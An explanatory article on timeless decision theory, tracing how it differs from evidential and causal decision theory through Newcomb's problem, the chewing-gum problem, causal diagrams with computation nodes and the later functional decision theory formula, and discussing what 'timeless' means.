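# Timeless decision theory: an agent's model of its own decision and the physical world

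## What dispute was timeless decision theory meant to settle?

Decision theory is the study of what an agent, human or machine, should do given what it believes and wants. Timeless decision theory (TDT) tells the agent to choose as if it were determining the output of the computation it carries out, everywhere that computation runs. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky first described TDT in 2009 and set it out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), written for the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

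TDT has two older rivals, and both hold that an agent should maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rivals differ on which probabilities to use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, while under causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the act it expects to cause the best outcome. These are usually the same act. Studying for an exam, for example, is good news about the result because it helps to bring that result about. Yudkowsky's case for TDT starts from two invented problems in which the act that would be the best news is not the one that would cause the best outcome. He thinks EDT and CDT each get one problem right and the other wrong.

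### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the older problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces an open box holding a visible $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already studied her and predicted her choice. It put the million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change what the boxes hold, and she knows all of this. Should she take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing)?

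| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99.9% of the time, whichever way a player chooses, and the player values every dollar equally. A follower of EDT calculates the expected payoff of each choice using the probability that the million is there given that choice. One-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $0 = $999,000. Two-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.001 × $1,001,000 + 0.999 × $1,000 = $2,000, so she one-boxes.

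The answer also holds for much less accurate predictors. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does the same calculation in pounds for a predictor the player believes is 95% accurate, and gets an expected payoff of £950,000 for taking one box and £51,000 for taking both. The two choices break even at an accuracy of 50.05%, barely better than chance.

A follower of CDT calculates the values differently. Let p be her probability that the closed box is already full. Her choice has no effect on that, so she uses the same p for both options. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she doesn't need to estimate it. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning, because one act does better than another in every possible state of the world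 and the choice cannot affect which state is actual.

The dominance argument for taking both boxes is hard to dismiss. If the closed box had no back and a friend of the player could see into it, the friend would advise her to take both boxes whether it held a million or nothing, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out. The player knows what the advice would be without hearing it. One-boxers answer that people who took one box went home with a million and people who took two went home with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the winning one-boxers already had a million in front of them before they chose. Taking one box didn't make them rich, just as buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich, even though business-class passengers are richer than those in economy.

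People have never agreed on how to answer Newcomb's problem. In 1974 Martin Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column to Nozick for *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, after Nozick had gone through the first 148 letters from readers trying to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine readers would take only the closed box and 37 would take both. The others proposed some form of cheating or objected that the set-up was impossible. Many one-boxers warned that the predictor would have foreseen the dominance argument too. Nozick thought this missed the point, since two-boxers fully expect to get $1,000 and still think that taking both is best.

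The conflict in this science-fiction story can also arise without a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the story's essential feature as an inferior act that is correlated with a good state of affairs but does not help produce it. The same thing happens when two prisoners who think alike must decide separately whether to inform on each other. One prisoner's silence is evidence that the other will stay silent too, but it does not influence him.

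### The chewing-gum problem

An agent that follows EDT gets the million in Newcomb's problem, but Solomon's problem is a reason to hesitate before adopting the theory. The name comes from a version about King Solomon by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Yudkowsky retells it with chewing gum, partly to avoid another common version, in which a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer and smoking itself is harmless. Readers know that smoking is harmful, which distracts them from the problem.

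In his version, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A later study finds out why. A gene, CGTA, makes its carriers prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. The gum itself helps, because the saliva it produces kills the bacteria responsible. The study reports these death rates:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
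| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows. Chewers die more often only because most of them carry the gene. Yudkowsky gives no figure for "most", so we will assume that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry it. The death rate among chewers is then 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%. Among abstainers it is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%. A follower of EDT who knows nothing else about her genes therefore doesn't chew the gum, because her decision to chew would be evidence of a much higher risk of death.

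A follower of CDT reasons that she already either has the gene or lacks it, so she uses the same probability of carrying it for both options, as she did with the closed box. Chewing cuts her risk of death by 10 percentage points if she has the gene and by 3 if she lacks it. At even odds of carrying it, her chance of death is 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she doesn't, so she chews.

Common sense supports CDT in this case. Nozick's own example, in Gardner, concerns a man who may have inherited from his father a gene that causes both a fatal disease and a scholarly temperament. He would rather be an academic, but he becomes a baseball player because ballplayers are less likely to have the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice may be evidence about who his father was, but it can't change that.

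### Two formulas and a wet pavement

Write u(x) for the utility of an outcome x, and let Σ stand for a sum over all the outcomes that might follow an act a. The two theories then differ in one place:

EDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(x) × p(x | a)

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(x) × p(x | do(a))

The expression p(x | a) is the probability of x given that one learns that a happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper called the quantity built from it the act's "value", meaning its worth as news, and reserved "utility" for the act's power to achieve the agent's goals. The "do" in the expression p(x | do(a)) is not part of ordinary probability theory. Yudkowsky takes this expression from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who defined it using causal diagrams, which are graphs that specify what each variable depends on, with arrows running from causes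 to effects.

Take a diagram with four variables. The season affects whether it rains, and it also affects whether someone has the sprinkler on. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet. The arrows commit the diagram to a claim about probabilities:

p(season, rain, sprinkler, wet) = p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season) × p(wet | rain, sprinkler)

In Yudkowsky's example, there is a 25% chance that it is summer, an 80% chance that a summer day is dry, a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on in summer, and a 99% chance that the pavement is wet on a dry day with the sprinkler on. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 6% that all four conditions hold.

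The season does not appear in the last factor of the formula, so someone who already knows about the rain and the sprinkler learns nothing more about the wetness of the pavement from knowing the season. Rain and sprinkler together *screen off* the season from the wetness. In general, A screens off B from C when learning B tells someone who already knows A nothing more about C.

Suppose a passer-by sees that the pavement is wet. She should think rain more likely than she did before, since inference can run against the arrows as well as along them. But if she empties a bucket of water over the pavement herself, she learns nothing about the weather from its being wet. Pearl's rule here is to delete every arrow that leads into "wet", set its value to "yes", and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. The factor p(wet | rain, sprinkler) drops out, and rain is as probable as it was before. This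 is an *intervention*, written do(wet = yes). Variables further down the arrows still depend on "wet", so the soaked pavement is still slippery.

Yudkowsky calls a description of the world a map and the world itself the territory. If someone sends one sock of a matched pair to the star Proxima Centauri and then sees that the sock left at home is black, she learns at once that the distant sock is black too. This changes her map without affecting the distant sock.

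Pearl's rule makes the disagreement about chewing gum precise. The diagram has arrows from the gene to chewing, from the gene to abscesses, and from chewing to abscesses. EDT treats the decision to chew as evidence about the gene, so it weights the death rates by p(gene | chew), which gives a death rate of 80.9% for chewing. CDT cuts the arrow from the gene to chewing and weights the same death rates by p(gene).

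In the diagram of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the player's state of mind that morning to the prediction, which determines what is in the closed box, and another runs to her choice. CDT cuts the arrow into the choice, so the choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains. In both diagrams, something in the past causes both the act and what the agent cares about. Gibbard and Harper concluded that the two problems have the same structure.

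EDT's defenders have tried to use screening off to show that the theory gives the sensible answer about gum, which is to chew it. In the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in 1984, an agent notices that she craves gum. The craving is already evidence about her genes, so if it screens off the act from the gene, chewing gives her no further bad news, and she can chew to protect her throat. For agents who can't read their own cravings, Eells proposed treating a tentative decision as evidence, deciding again in light of it, and repeating this until the decision stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that nothing guarantees it will. Worse for a one-boxer, Eells held that the same procedure leads the player to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and so to miss out on the million.

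### Nozick's question

Plenty of people would like to take one box and chew the gum. Neither older theory, followed consistently, lets them. Are they simply confused?

Perhaps they are responding to the stakes. Nozick suggested in 1993 that people weigh the evidential and causal sums together, and in Newcomb's problem the evidential sum favours one choice by nearly a million dollars, while the causal sum favours the other by a thousand. Yudkowsky designed another problem, Newcomb's Soda, to rule out this explanation. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas without knowing which. The first soda gives them an unconscious leaning towards chocolate ice cream, and the second towards vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive an extra $1,000. Of past subjects who ate each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

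EDT's formula values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, the same values it gives one-boxing and two-boxing when the predictor is right 90% of the time. Causally, vanilla and two-boxing are each better by $1,000. A fixed mixture of the evidential and causal values must therefore treat the two problems alike, so if it favours one box it also favours chocolate. But when Yudkowsky gave both problems to four friends who were new to them, three took one box, and all three also settled on vanilla, one of them after first saying chocolate. He admits that four friends are hardly a survey, but their answers show that some people choose both one box and vanilla, a combination that no such mixture produces.

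He also offers a preliminary reason to think the combination is coherent. Suppose the player can bind herself to a choice before the predictor studies her. Even a follower of CDT would then bind herself to taking one box, because the binding would cause the million to appear. But she would never bind herself to give up gum, however early she could do so, because she was born with or without the gene. This suggests that the problems differ in structure. It doesn't show that one-boxing is right once the predictor has left. A defender of CDT can accept the argument and still maintain that only the early binding causes the million, not the later choice.

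In 1969 Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, set Newcomb's problem beside two cases of the gum kind and asked one-boxers "what is the difference between Newcomb's example and the other two examples" that justifies ignoring dominance in the first and obeying it in the others. He did not think that failing to answer would prove them wrong, since whatever makes one case harder than another might also be a reason to decide it differently. TDT is meant to supply the difference. The predictor's guess depends on the same computation that produces the player's choice, but the gene does not. Yudkowsky adds this computation to the causal diagram as a separate variable.

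## How does the theory represent an agent's own decision?

Yudkowsky introduces the new variable with an arithmetic example that involves no decision. He thinks anyone who uses causal diagrams needs such variables, including people who would take both boxes.

### Two calculators

Distant events can be correlated even though neither affects the other. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends them in sealed envelopes, one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place an assistant rolls a second die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelope is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune is at least 5. A causal diagram that includes only the assistants' dice does not represent this correlation. Adding a variable for the number in the envelopes, with an arrow to each sum, fixes this.

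A causal diagram works only if whatever it leaves out affects its variables independently. This requirement is the Markov condition, and the diagram without the envelopes violates it. An observer who opens an envelope and reads the number learns nothing more about Neptune's sum from hearing Mongolia's.

The next example has a calculator in each place. Both will multiply 678 by 987 and show the answer at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, so close together in time that light couldn't carry a message from one to the other. Before then, an observer visits both machines, checks every transistor, and becomes confident that they will multiply correctly. She doesn't work out the answer herself, and knows only that it is either 669186 or 669168, which she thinks are equally likely.

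She should expect the two displays to match, but an ordinary causal diagram treats them as independent. The calculators may be alike because the same factory made them, but she has already inspected both, so learning about the factory would tell her nothing new. According to the diagram, her inspection should therefore screen off one display from the other, just as opening the envelope screened off one sum from the other. The diagram then gives a probability of 50% × 50% = 25% that both displays show 669186, when it should be 50%, and a probability of 50% that they disagree, when it should be zero.

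Yudkowsky uses four bets to show that nobody would act on the diagram's figures. The last two columns of the table below give each bet's average payout, first if the screens are independent and then if they must match.

| The bet wins if | Price | Prize | Average payout, independent | Average payout, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia shows 669186 | $1 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Neptune shows 669168 | $1 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
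| Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 | $0.10 | $100 | $25 | $0 |
| Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168 | $2 | $2.10 | about $1.58 | $2.10 |

The observer would gladly take either of the first two bets. She would refuse the third even at ten cents, and she would accept the fourth, which Yudkowsky calls "free money". Someone who believed the screens were independent would accept the third and refuse the fourth.

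He solves this by adding a *computation node*, a variable that stands for the unknown output of a computation, in this case the product of 678 and 987. The factory has an arrow to each calculator, each calculator has an arrow to its own screen, and the computation node has an arrow to each screen. Each reliable calculator shows the product with probability 1, so the probability that both show 669186 is now the probability that the product is 669186, which is 50%.

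The observer can't look at the node directly, so she can learn its value only from a physical process that carries out the multiplication, such as a pocket calculator or someone working on paper. She can also combine evidence from several such processes. In an earlier blog post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines three slightly unreliable calculators working on 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, people conclude that the answer is probably 56,088, much as they would use three imperfect thermometers to estimate one temperature.

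The observer has enough information about the machines, but she doesn't know everything that follows from it. This is called *logical uncertainty*. Yudkowsky includes the node to represent this uncertainty, and he denies that it is an extra cause acting on the screens. Someone who could see every consequence of their beliefs wouldn't need the node.

A statistician might object that 678 × 987 is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to give it a probability. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll already written down in a sealed envelope is fixed too. He also offers a forced choice between two gambles. In one, the chooser dies if the product is 669186. In the other, she dies unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, which gives her a 15 in 16 chance of dying. A sensible person who can't do the multiplication picks the first, and enough choices like this would reveal that she gives the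 product a probability close to 50%. (The product is in fact 669186, so she would be unlucky.)

### Andy and his copy

"Multiply by 987" is an algorithm whose output depends on the number it is given. Yudkowsky calls an algorithm with all its inputs fixed a *computation*, so 678 × 987 is a computation and has exactly one output. A way of making decisions is also an algorithm. When it is applied to a particular set of beliefs, goals and circumstances, it becomes a computation whose single output is the decision.

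Yudkowsky first argues that a model should treat decisions as having causes. Experimenters know that their own decisions have causes, although Pearl's interventions can make an experimenter seem to act from outside the world, because they cut every arrow into the variable she sets. Someone testing whether wetting the pavement affects the weather should toss a coin to decide when to pour the water. If she relied on her own judgement, she might wait for the rain to stop, and would then find that pouring water goes with dry weather. Researchers assign patients in clinical trials at random for the same reason.

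This justifies arrows into a decision but doesn't require a computation node. The node becomes necessary when the same computation runs in more than one place, as it did with the calculators. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a human mind running on a computer, or any other agent that experimenters can copy exactly.

Andy arrives at 7 a.m. to play Newcomb's game. The experimenters copy him and his surroundings and run the copy until it chooses. If the copy takes only the closed box, they put $1,000,000 in it, and otherwise they leave it empty. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording the copy heard, which truthfully tells him that the experimenters have already filled the box or left it empty, and then he chooses.

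The causal diagram, with a computation node for Andy's decision, has these arrows:

- from Andy at 7 a.m. to the copy, and to Andy at 8 a.m.
- from the output of Andy's computation to the copy's choice, and to Andy's choice at 8 a.m.
- from the copy's choice to the contents of the closed box
- from the contents of the box and Andy's choice at 8 a.m. to the payoff

Yudkowsky calls such a diagram a *timeless decision diagram*. Someone who knew everything about Andy at 7 a.m. might still be unable to work out what he would choose, but she would expect the two choices to match. Her knowledge of Andy that morning therefore doesn't screen off one choice from the other.

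A follower of TDT intervenes on the computation node. If its value is "take one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill the closed box, and Andy takes only that box at 8 a.m., for a payoff of $1,000,000. If the value is "take both", the copy takes both, the closed box stays empty, and Andy gets $1,000. He therefore takes one box. A follower of CDT would instead intervene on the choice at 8 a.m., which has no arrow to the closed box, so the dominance argument would favor taking both.

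The blog post *Decision theory* (2009) compares three variables that an agent could imagine setting: its physical action, its "innards", and the output of its algorithm. Setting the action gives CDT. Innards are the physical machinery between what the agent senses and what it does, such as Andy's brain or circuitry. An agent that imagines setting its innards takes one box if the predictor has scanned them, since different innards would have produced a different scan.

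An agent can take one box in the usual version of Newcomb's problem without a computation node, but the node makes a difference when nobody scans the agent. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Suppose the other player is an AI called Clippy, which can't examine the agent but probably runs the same algorithm. An agent that imagines setting its own internal physical state sees no physical way for that to affect Clippy's move, so it betrays. An agent that imagines setting the algorithm's output expects Clippy's move to change with its own, so it cooperates if it thinks they are likely enough to share an algorithm.

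Yudkowsky also argues that the diagram for Andy should be the same whoever uses it. He imagines Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games in which the predictor was always right. When the next player takes only the closed box, Bob confidently infers that it holds a million dollars. But when Bob's own turn comes, he switches to a diagram in which his choice is no evidence about what the box holds, and Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

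The switch can cost Bob money. Suppose the predictor has filled the closed box in 63 of the last 100 games, and Bob uses that as his probability that it is full now. He sees a third button, which takes both boxes and places a $100 bet at 5-for-1 that the closed box is full. He calculates that the bet returns $315 on average, so he presses the button. He loses the $100, because the predictor leaves the box empty for people who take both. Yudkowsky accepts that Bob can avoid this loss if he knows in advance that he will take both boxes, so the example doesn't count against a causal decision theorist who can predict himself.

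### A predictor that makes mistakes

Newcomb's predictor might find a short cut to Andy's decision without running an exact copy of him. Carl Friedrich Gauss is supposed to have used a short cut as a schoolboy to add the numbers from 1 to 100 in moments. If the predictor's short cut provably gives the same answer as Andy's own reasoning, the same computation node can represent both.

More realistically, the predictor might simulate Andy in a million rooms with walls of different colours, none of them the colour of the real room. If 999 in every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, it can predict with 99.9% confidence that the real one will too. Yudkowsky represents this with an arrow from the node for Andy's computation to an ordinary variable for the prediction, which has a 99.9% chance of matching the node's value.

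Intervening on the node then gives the same expected payoffs as EDT's formula, $999,000 for one box and $2,000 for both, though an EDT agent gets the probabilities by treating her choice as evidence. Suppose Andy thinks the prediction may have nothing to do with his reasoning, and let r be the probability that it matches his choice because both come from the same computation. Otherwise, the contents of the box are independent of his choice. One-boxing is then better by r × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so he should take one box if r is above one in a thousand.

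The arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction is harder to justify. Yudkowsky draws it because changing the computation would change the prediction, while tampering with the prediction wouldn't change Andy. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and attributes the problem to causal diagrams. They suit chains of physical events, in which knowing the first event usually leaves some doubt about the last, whereas knowing the first step of a proof settles all the others. The relation between a calculation and an approximation of it shares features with both kinds of chain, and Yudkowsky leaves it to others to combine them properly. If the arrow led someone to assign a high probability to something that logic shows to be improbable, he would drop it and look for another method.

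### Why a follower of TDT chews gum

The gum problem has no predictor and no copies of the agent, so it isn't obvious that a computation node belongs in it. Yudkowsky starts by asking how chewing could remain evidence of the gene once people have read the study. If everyone followed CDT, everyone who read the study would start to chew whether or not they had the gene, so their chewing would no longer be evidence of it.

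To preserve the correlation between the gene and chewing gum, the example assumes that the gene changes how people make decisions. People without the gene run a computation, E, which follows EDT and outputs "avoid gum". People with it run a different computation, X, which outputs "chew gum". Louie has read the study and is deciding whether to chew gum, but he doesn't know which computation he runs.

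The new diagram keeps the arrows between the gene, chewing and abscesses, and adds arrows from the computations E and X to the decision to chew. People with the gene do what X outputs, and people without it do what E outputs. No arrow runs from the gene to E or X, because the gene affects which computation a person runs but not what that computation outputs, just as the calculator factory does not affect the product of 678 and 987.

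Setting the output of X therefore leaves the probability of having the gene unchanged. Suppose Louie thinks he has an even chance of carrying it. Using the death rates from the study, his overall risk of death is:

X outputs "chew": 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%

X outputs "avoid": 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

The 11% appears in both lines because people without the gene run E and avoid gum whatever X outputs. Chewing is the better choice as long as Louie has some chance of carrying the gene. If he notices that he reasons like the other carriers and concludes that he has the gene, he should still chew, because gum protects carriers too.

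This is Yudkowsky's answer to Nozick, who asked why one-boxers ignore dominance in one problem and obey it in the other. A follower of EDT thinks that if she avoided gum, she would probably turn out not to have the gene. If she does have it, she is imagining that X outputs "avoid" in her case and "chew" in everyone else's. If X had output "avoid", every carrier would have avoided gum, and avoiding it would no longer suggest that she lacks the gene. A follower of CDT who plays Newcomb's game makes the same mistake of supposing that one computation gives two different answers when he imagines that Andy takes one box while his copy takes both.

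The argument depends on the story about the gene, which is rather contrived. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that introduced TDT's successor, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) later worked through a version in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. They assumed that the lesion gives people different desires, so that people with it and people without it run different decision functions. Smoking is worth $1,000 to those who enjoy it, and an agent with such desires who assigns probability p to having the lesion gains p × $1,000 on average by smoking. But they also noted that in a population of EDT followers nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. They called the problem "badly confused" and advised philosophers to abandon it. If they are right, the problem is a poor test of EDT, though TDT's answer, chewing gum, is still correct.

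### From a rule to a formula

The 2010 paper states TDT's decision rule in words. An agent's computation works out how good the world would be, on average, for each output it might return, and then returns the output with the best average. Every faithful copy of the computation does the same, so they all return the same output.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* had already condensed this into one sentence: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement." Yudkowsky meant this to cover what any copy or simulation of the agent returns as well.

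A three-sentence version in the same post describes how an agent should do this. The agent first draws a causal diagram that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations. It then takes account of everything it knows about the starting conditions of its own decision computation, which screens off the outside influences that made it the kind of agent it is. Finally, it works out what would follow from each possible decision by intervening on the node for its own output. For Andy, the second step means fixing what he was like at 7 a.m., so only the output of his computation remains unknown.

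Yudkowsky held back the formal algorithm when he stated the rule in 2010. He wanted to add some steps related to an idea of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, called ratifiability, which is roughly that a good choice should still look best to someone who knows she has made it. Yudkowsky and Soares dropped the need for those steps in functional decision theory (FDT). Their formula is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(F = a))

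Its symbols have these meanings:

- P is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in its model.
- G is a graph of how those variables depend on one another.
- x is what the agent has observed.
- A is the set of available actions, and a is one of them.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the condition after the bar.
- F is the variable in the model that stands for the output of FDT when it runs on P, G and x.
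- "argmax" picks the action that makes the expression after it as large as possible.

This explanation uses F as shorthand for the variable that represents FDT's output. In the paper, the variable has the same name as the left-hand side of the formula, with its inputs underlined to show that the name is only a label. The agent can run FDT to find out what FDT outputs without circularity, because it needs only a variable for the output and doesn't have to know its value beforehand. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can contain and use an accurate description of itself.

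Suppose an agent following FDT faces a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Setting F to "take one box" gives a 99% chance that the closed box is full and an expected payoff of $990,000. Setting F to "take both" gives a 1% chance that it is full and an expected payoff of $11,000.

A natural objection is that an agent that follows this argument is nearly certain it will take one box, so it is about 99% sure that the million is there and seems to have no reason not to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to evaluate taking both, the agent must set F to "take both", and in its graph the prediction depends on F. Its confidence that the box is full is a belief about the actual world and doesn't apply to the hypothetical one. A defender of CDT will answer that the box should stay full in the hypothetical world too, since the agent's action can't empty it. The formula doesn't settle this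 dispute, because the two sides disagree about which arrows belong in the graph.

### What changed, and what is still missing

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that these arrows represent *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Two calculators adding 6,288 and 1,048 are related in this way even if humans made one and aliens made the other. The same is true of an agent and a predictor with an accurate mental model of her. A coincidental similarity, such as two calculators both being pink, doesn't count, because choosing a different colour for one would not have changed the colour of the other.

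Functional decision theory treats causal dependence as a special case of a broader kind of dependence. A scribe who copies down whatever a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else, which is an ordinary causal connection. When a follower of functional decision theory imagines choosing differently, she keeps track of both causal and non-causal connections, while a follower of causal decision theory keeps track only of the causal ones.

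The formula changed less, since the 2009 post already had one of the same general form. It multiplied the utility of each outcome by the probability that the outcome would follow if "this computation" yielded a given action. The 2017 version states the inputs explicitly. It also has the agent intervene on a different variable for each observation, instead of updating its probabilities first.

Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote their formula with an operator called "true", which would take any logical sentence and give what the world would be like if that sentence were true. They didn't know how to define this operator, so they used Pearl's "do" instead and required someone to supply the graph G with the right arrows already in it. These include the arrow that Yudkowsky had considered somewhat ad hoc in 2010. Supplying the graph makes the formula precise, but it doesn't explain why that arrow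 should be there.

The 2010 paper also doesn't explain where the probabilities over computations come from. The observer of the calculators could assign 50% to each answer only because there were two and she had no reason to favour either. For other cases Yudkowsky suggests, for the moment, "ask a human mathematician". He considers the question separate from the decision rule, and for the agent's own node he is right, since intervening on a node overrides its previous probability. But an agent often needs probabilities for other computations too. In the game with Clippy, for example, it has to estimate how likely Clippy is to run the same algorithm, and the decision rule doesn't provide that estimate.

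In 2009, Yudkowsky also said he didn't know how to draw a diagram for computations that depend on other computations, or for computations that reason about each other without simulating each other exactly. This difficulty is easy to miss in philosophers' puzzles, because the story specifies what depends on what. He estimated that if the diagrams were set up correctly, TDT would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature.

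A commenter on the post soon described a problem that exposes one of these gaps. The player submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that all follow TDT. Each side gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each TDT program has access to the code of the player's program, but is equally likely to face that program or another TDT program, and can't tell which.

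If the player submits a CDT program, an opposing TDT program has an expected payoff of 2.5 if it cooperates, since the other TDT programs will cooperate with it and the CDT program won't. Its expected payoff is only 1 if it defects, since the other TDT programs would then defect too. It therefore cooperates, while the CDT program defects and collects 6. A TDT program in the player's place would have cooperated and collected 5, so even a player who follows TDT should submit the CDT program. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for simpler cases, in which the other party responds directly to the agent's decision. Here the opponents respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs, a case he had already listed as an open problem.

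By 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares thought finding the right graph was perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Pearl had shown how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence and weren't sure Pearl's framework could provide one.

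## What is timeless about it, and does it require time to be unreal?

Time behaves normally in the story of Andy and his copy, where every cause comes before its effects. But some readers take the name "timeless decision theory" to mean that the theory denies that time is real, and conclude that anyone who thinks time passes should reject it.

Yudkowsky used the name in public before he had explained the theory, which left people to guess what it meant. In 2009 Wei Dai, who had just published a proposal of his own, asked why he hadn't said earlier that TDT mainly had to do with logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky quoted the question at the top of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. People have since taken "timeless" to mean at least four things:

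- The decision is the output of a computation, and a computation has no date.
- The theory's advice does not depend on when the agent considers the problem.
- The agent does what it would have committed itself to doing at the start.
- Physical time is unreal.

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper supports the claims about the computation and about the advice. The claim about commitment describes updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Wei Dai's proposal, better than it describes TDT. TDT does not require the claim about physical time.

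### An output with no date

The calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune display their answers at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, but it would be odd to say that 678 × 987 equals 669186 on Tuesday. It would also be odd to date Andy's decision. If his copy chooses at 7:30 and Andy chooses at 8, the diagram has one computation node with an arrow to each choice, and there is no more reason to date the node to one time than to the other. If the experimenters ran another exact copy a century later, the same node would need an arrow to that choice too.

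This doesn't mean that Andy decides in an instant, or outside time, though the ideas are easy to confuse. For example, in the comments on Chris_Leong's (2018) LessWrong post, *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, Gordon Seidoh Worley worried that "timelessness" might be a trap for designers of decision theories. He wrote that real agents have limited computing power and limited information at any particular time, and that they revise their decisions as they learn and think more. Chris_Leong replied that "timeless" doesn't refer to this.

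The reply is right about TDT. A calculator takes time to multiply two numbers, but their product has no location in time. Limits on thinking time do, however, affect which computation an agent runs. Suppose Andy has to answer within ten minutes, and his copy runs on a faster computer with the same deadline. The copy can do more reasoning in that time and might reach a different answer. The two would then be running different computations, and a single node could no longer represent both. Anyone who draws the diagram has to include the amount of reasoning each can do as an input.

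### Advice that doesn't change with the hour

Yudkowsky's paper discusses dynamic consistency. Roughly, an agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out its plans when the time comes, provided it has learned nothing unexpected. Judging by the amounts of money involved, a follower of CDT who plays Newcomb's game fails this test badly.

Suppose the predictor will study her at 7 a.m. and is right 99.9% of the time. At 6 a.m. she can see that she will take both boxes if nothing stops her, which gives her an expected payoff of $2,000. If she could bind herself to take one box, she would expect $999,000, so she should pay up to $997,000 to be bound. By 8 a.m. the predictor has gone, and she calculates that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so she would pay up to $1,000 to be released from the arrangement she had paid for. Nothing has surprised her in the meantime,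 since she knew at 6 a.m. that the box would be full or empty by 8.

A follower of TDT makes the same calculation at 6 a.m. and at 8 a.m. She sets the node for her computation to "take one box" and finds that the predictor foresees this and fills the closed box. The only difference is that the prediction and the filling are still to come at 6 a.m. and have already happened by 8 a.m. She therefore has no reason to pay for the binding, unless she is afraid of making a mistake.

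The paper's next section concerns invariance, the requirement that a preference shouldn't depend on how someone describes the options. A patient who hears that 90 in 100 people survive an operation should make the same choice as one who hears that 10 in 100 die. The requirement extends naturally to time, so that an agent's choice shouldn't depend on when it deliberates if it has no new information. Yudkowsky pairs invariance with reflective consistency, which an agent has if it wouldn't choose to replace its own way of deciding. He argues that a CDT or EDT agent that can rewrite itself will choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems.

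That class has limits, which show what is "timeless" about TDT. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at 6 a.m. If the predictor will study it at 7, the agent will rewrite itself to take one box, because doing so will cause the million to appear. But if the predictor already studied it at 5, rewriting can't affect the box, so the agent will keep its policy of taking both. Its new program would therefore have to contain a date, with one rule for predictions made before 6 a.m. that day and another for predictions made afterwards, whereas TDT uses the same rule for both.

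A follower of TDT can still change her mind when she learns something new. If Andy found out at 7:50 that the experimenters had ignored his copy and tossed a coin to decide whether to fill the box, he should take both boxes.

### A commitment made at the start

Worley's second suggestion in the same discussion was that the goal might have been an agent that avoids traps by not letting its decision depend on whether it has already seen an outcome. This requires more than dynamic consistency, because seeing an outcome usually tells an agent something new. Chris_Leong then explained the name in a similar way, writing that timeless decision theories involve imagining an agent at the start of time and working out how it would bind itself to act if the present situation ever came up.

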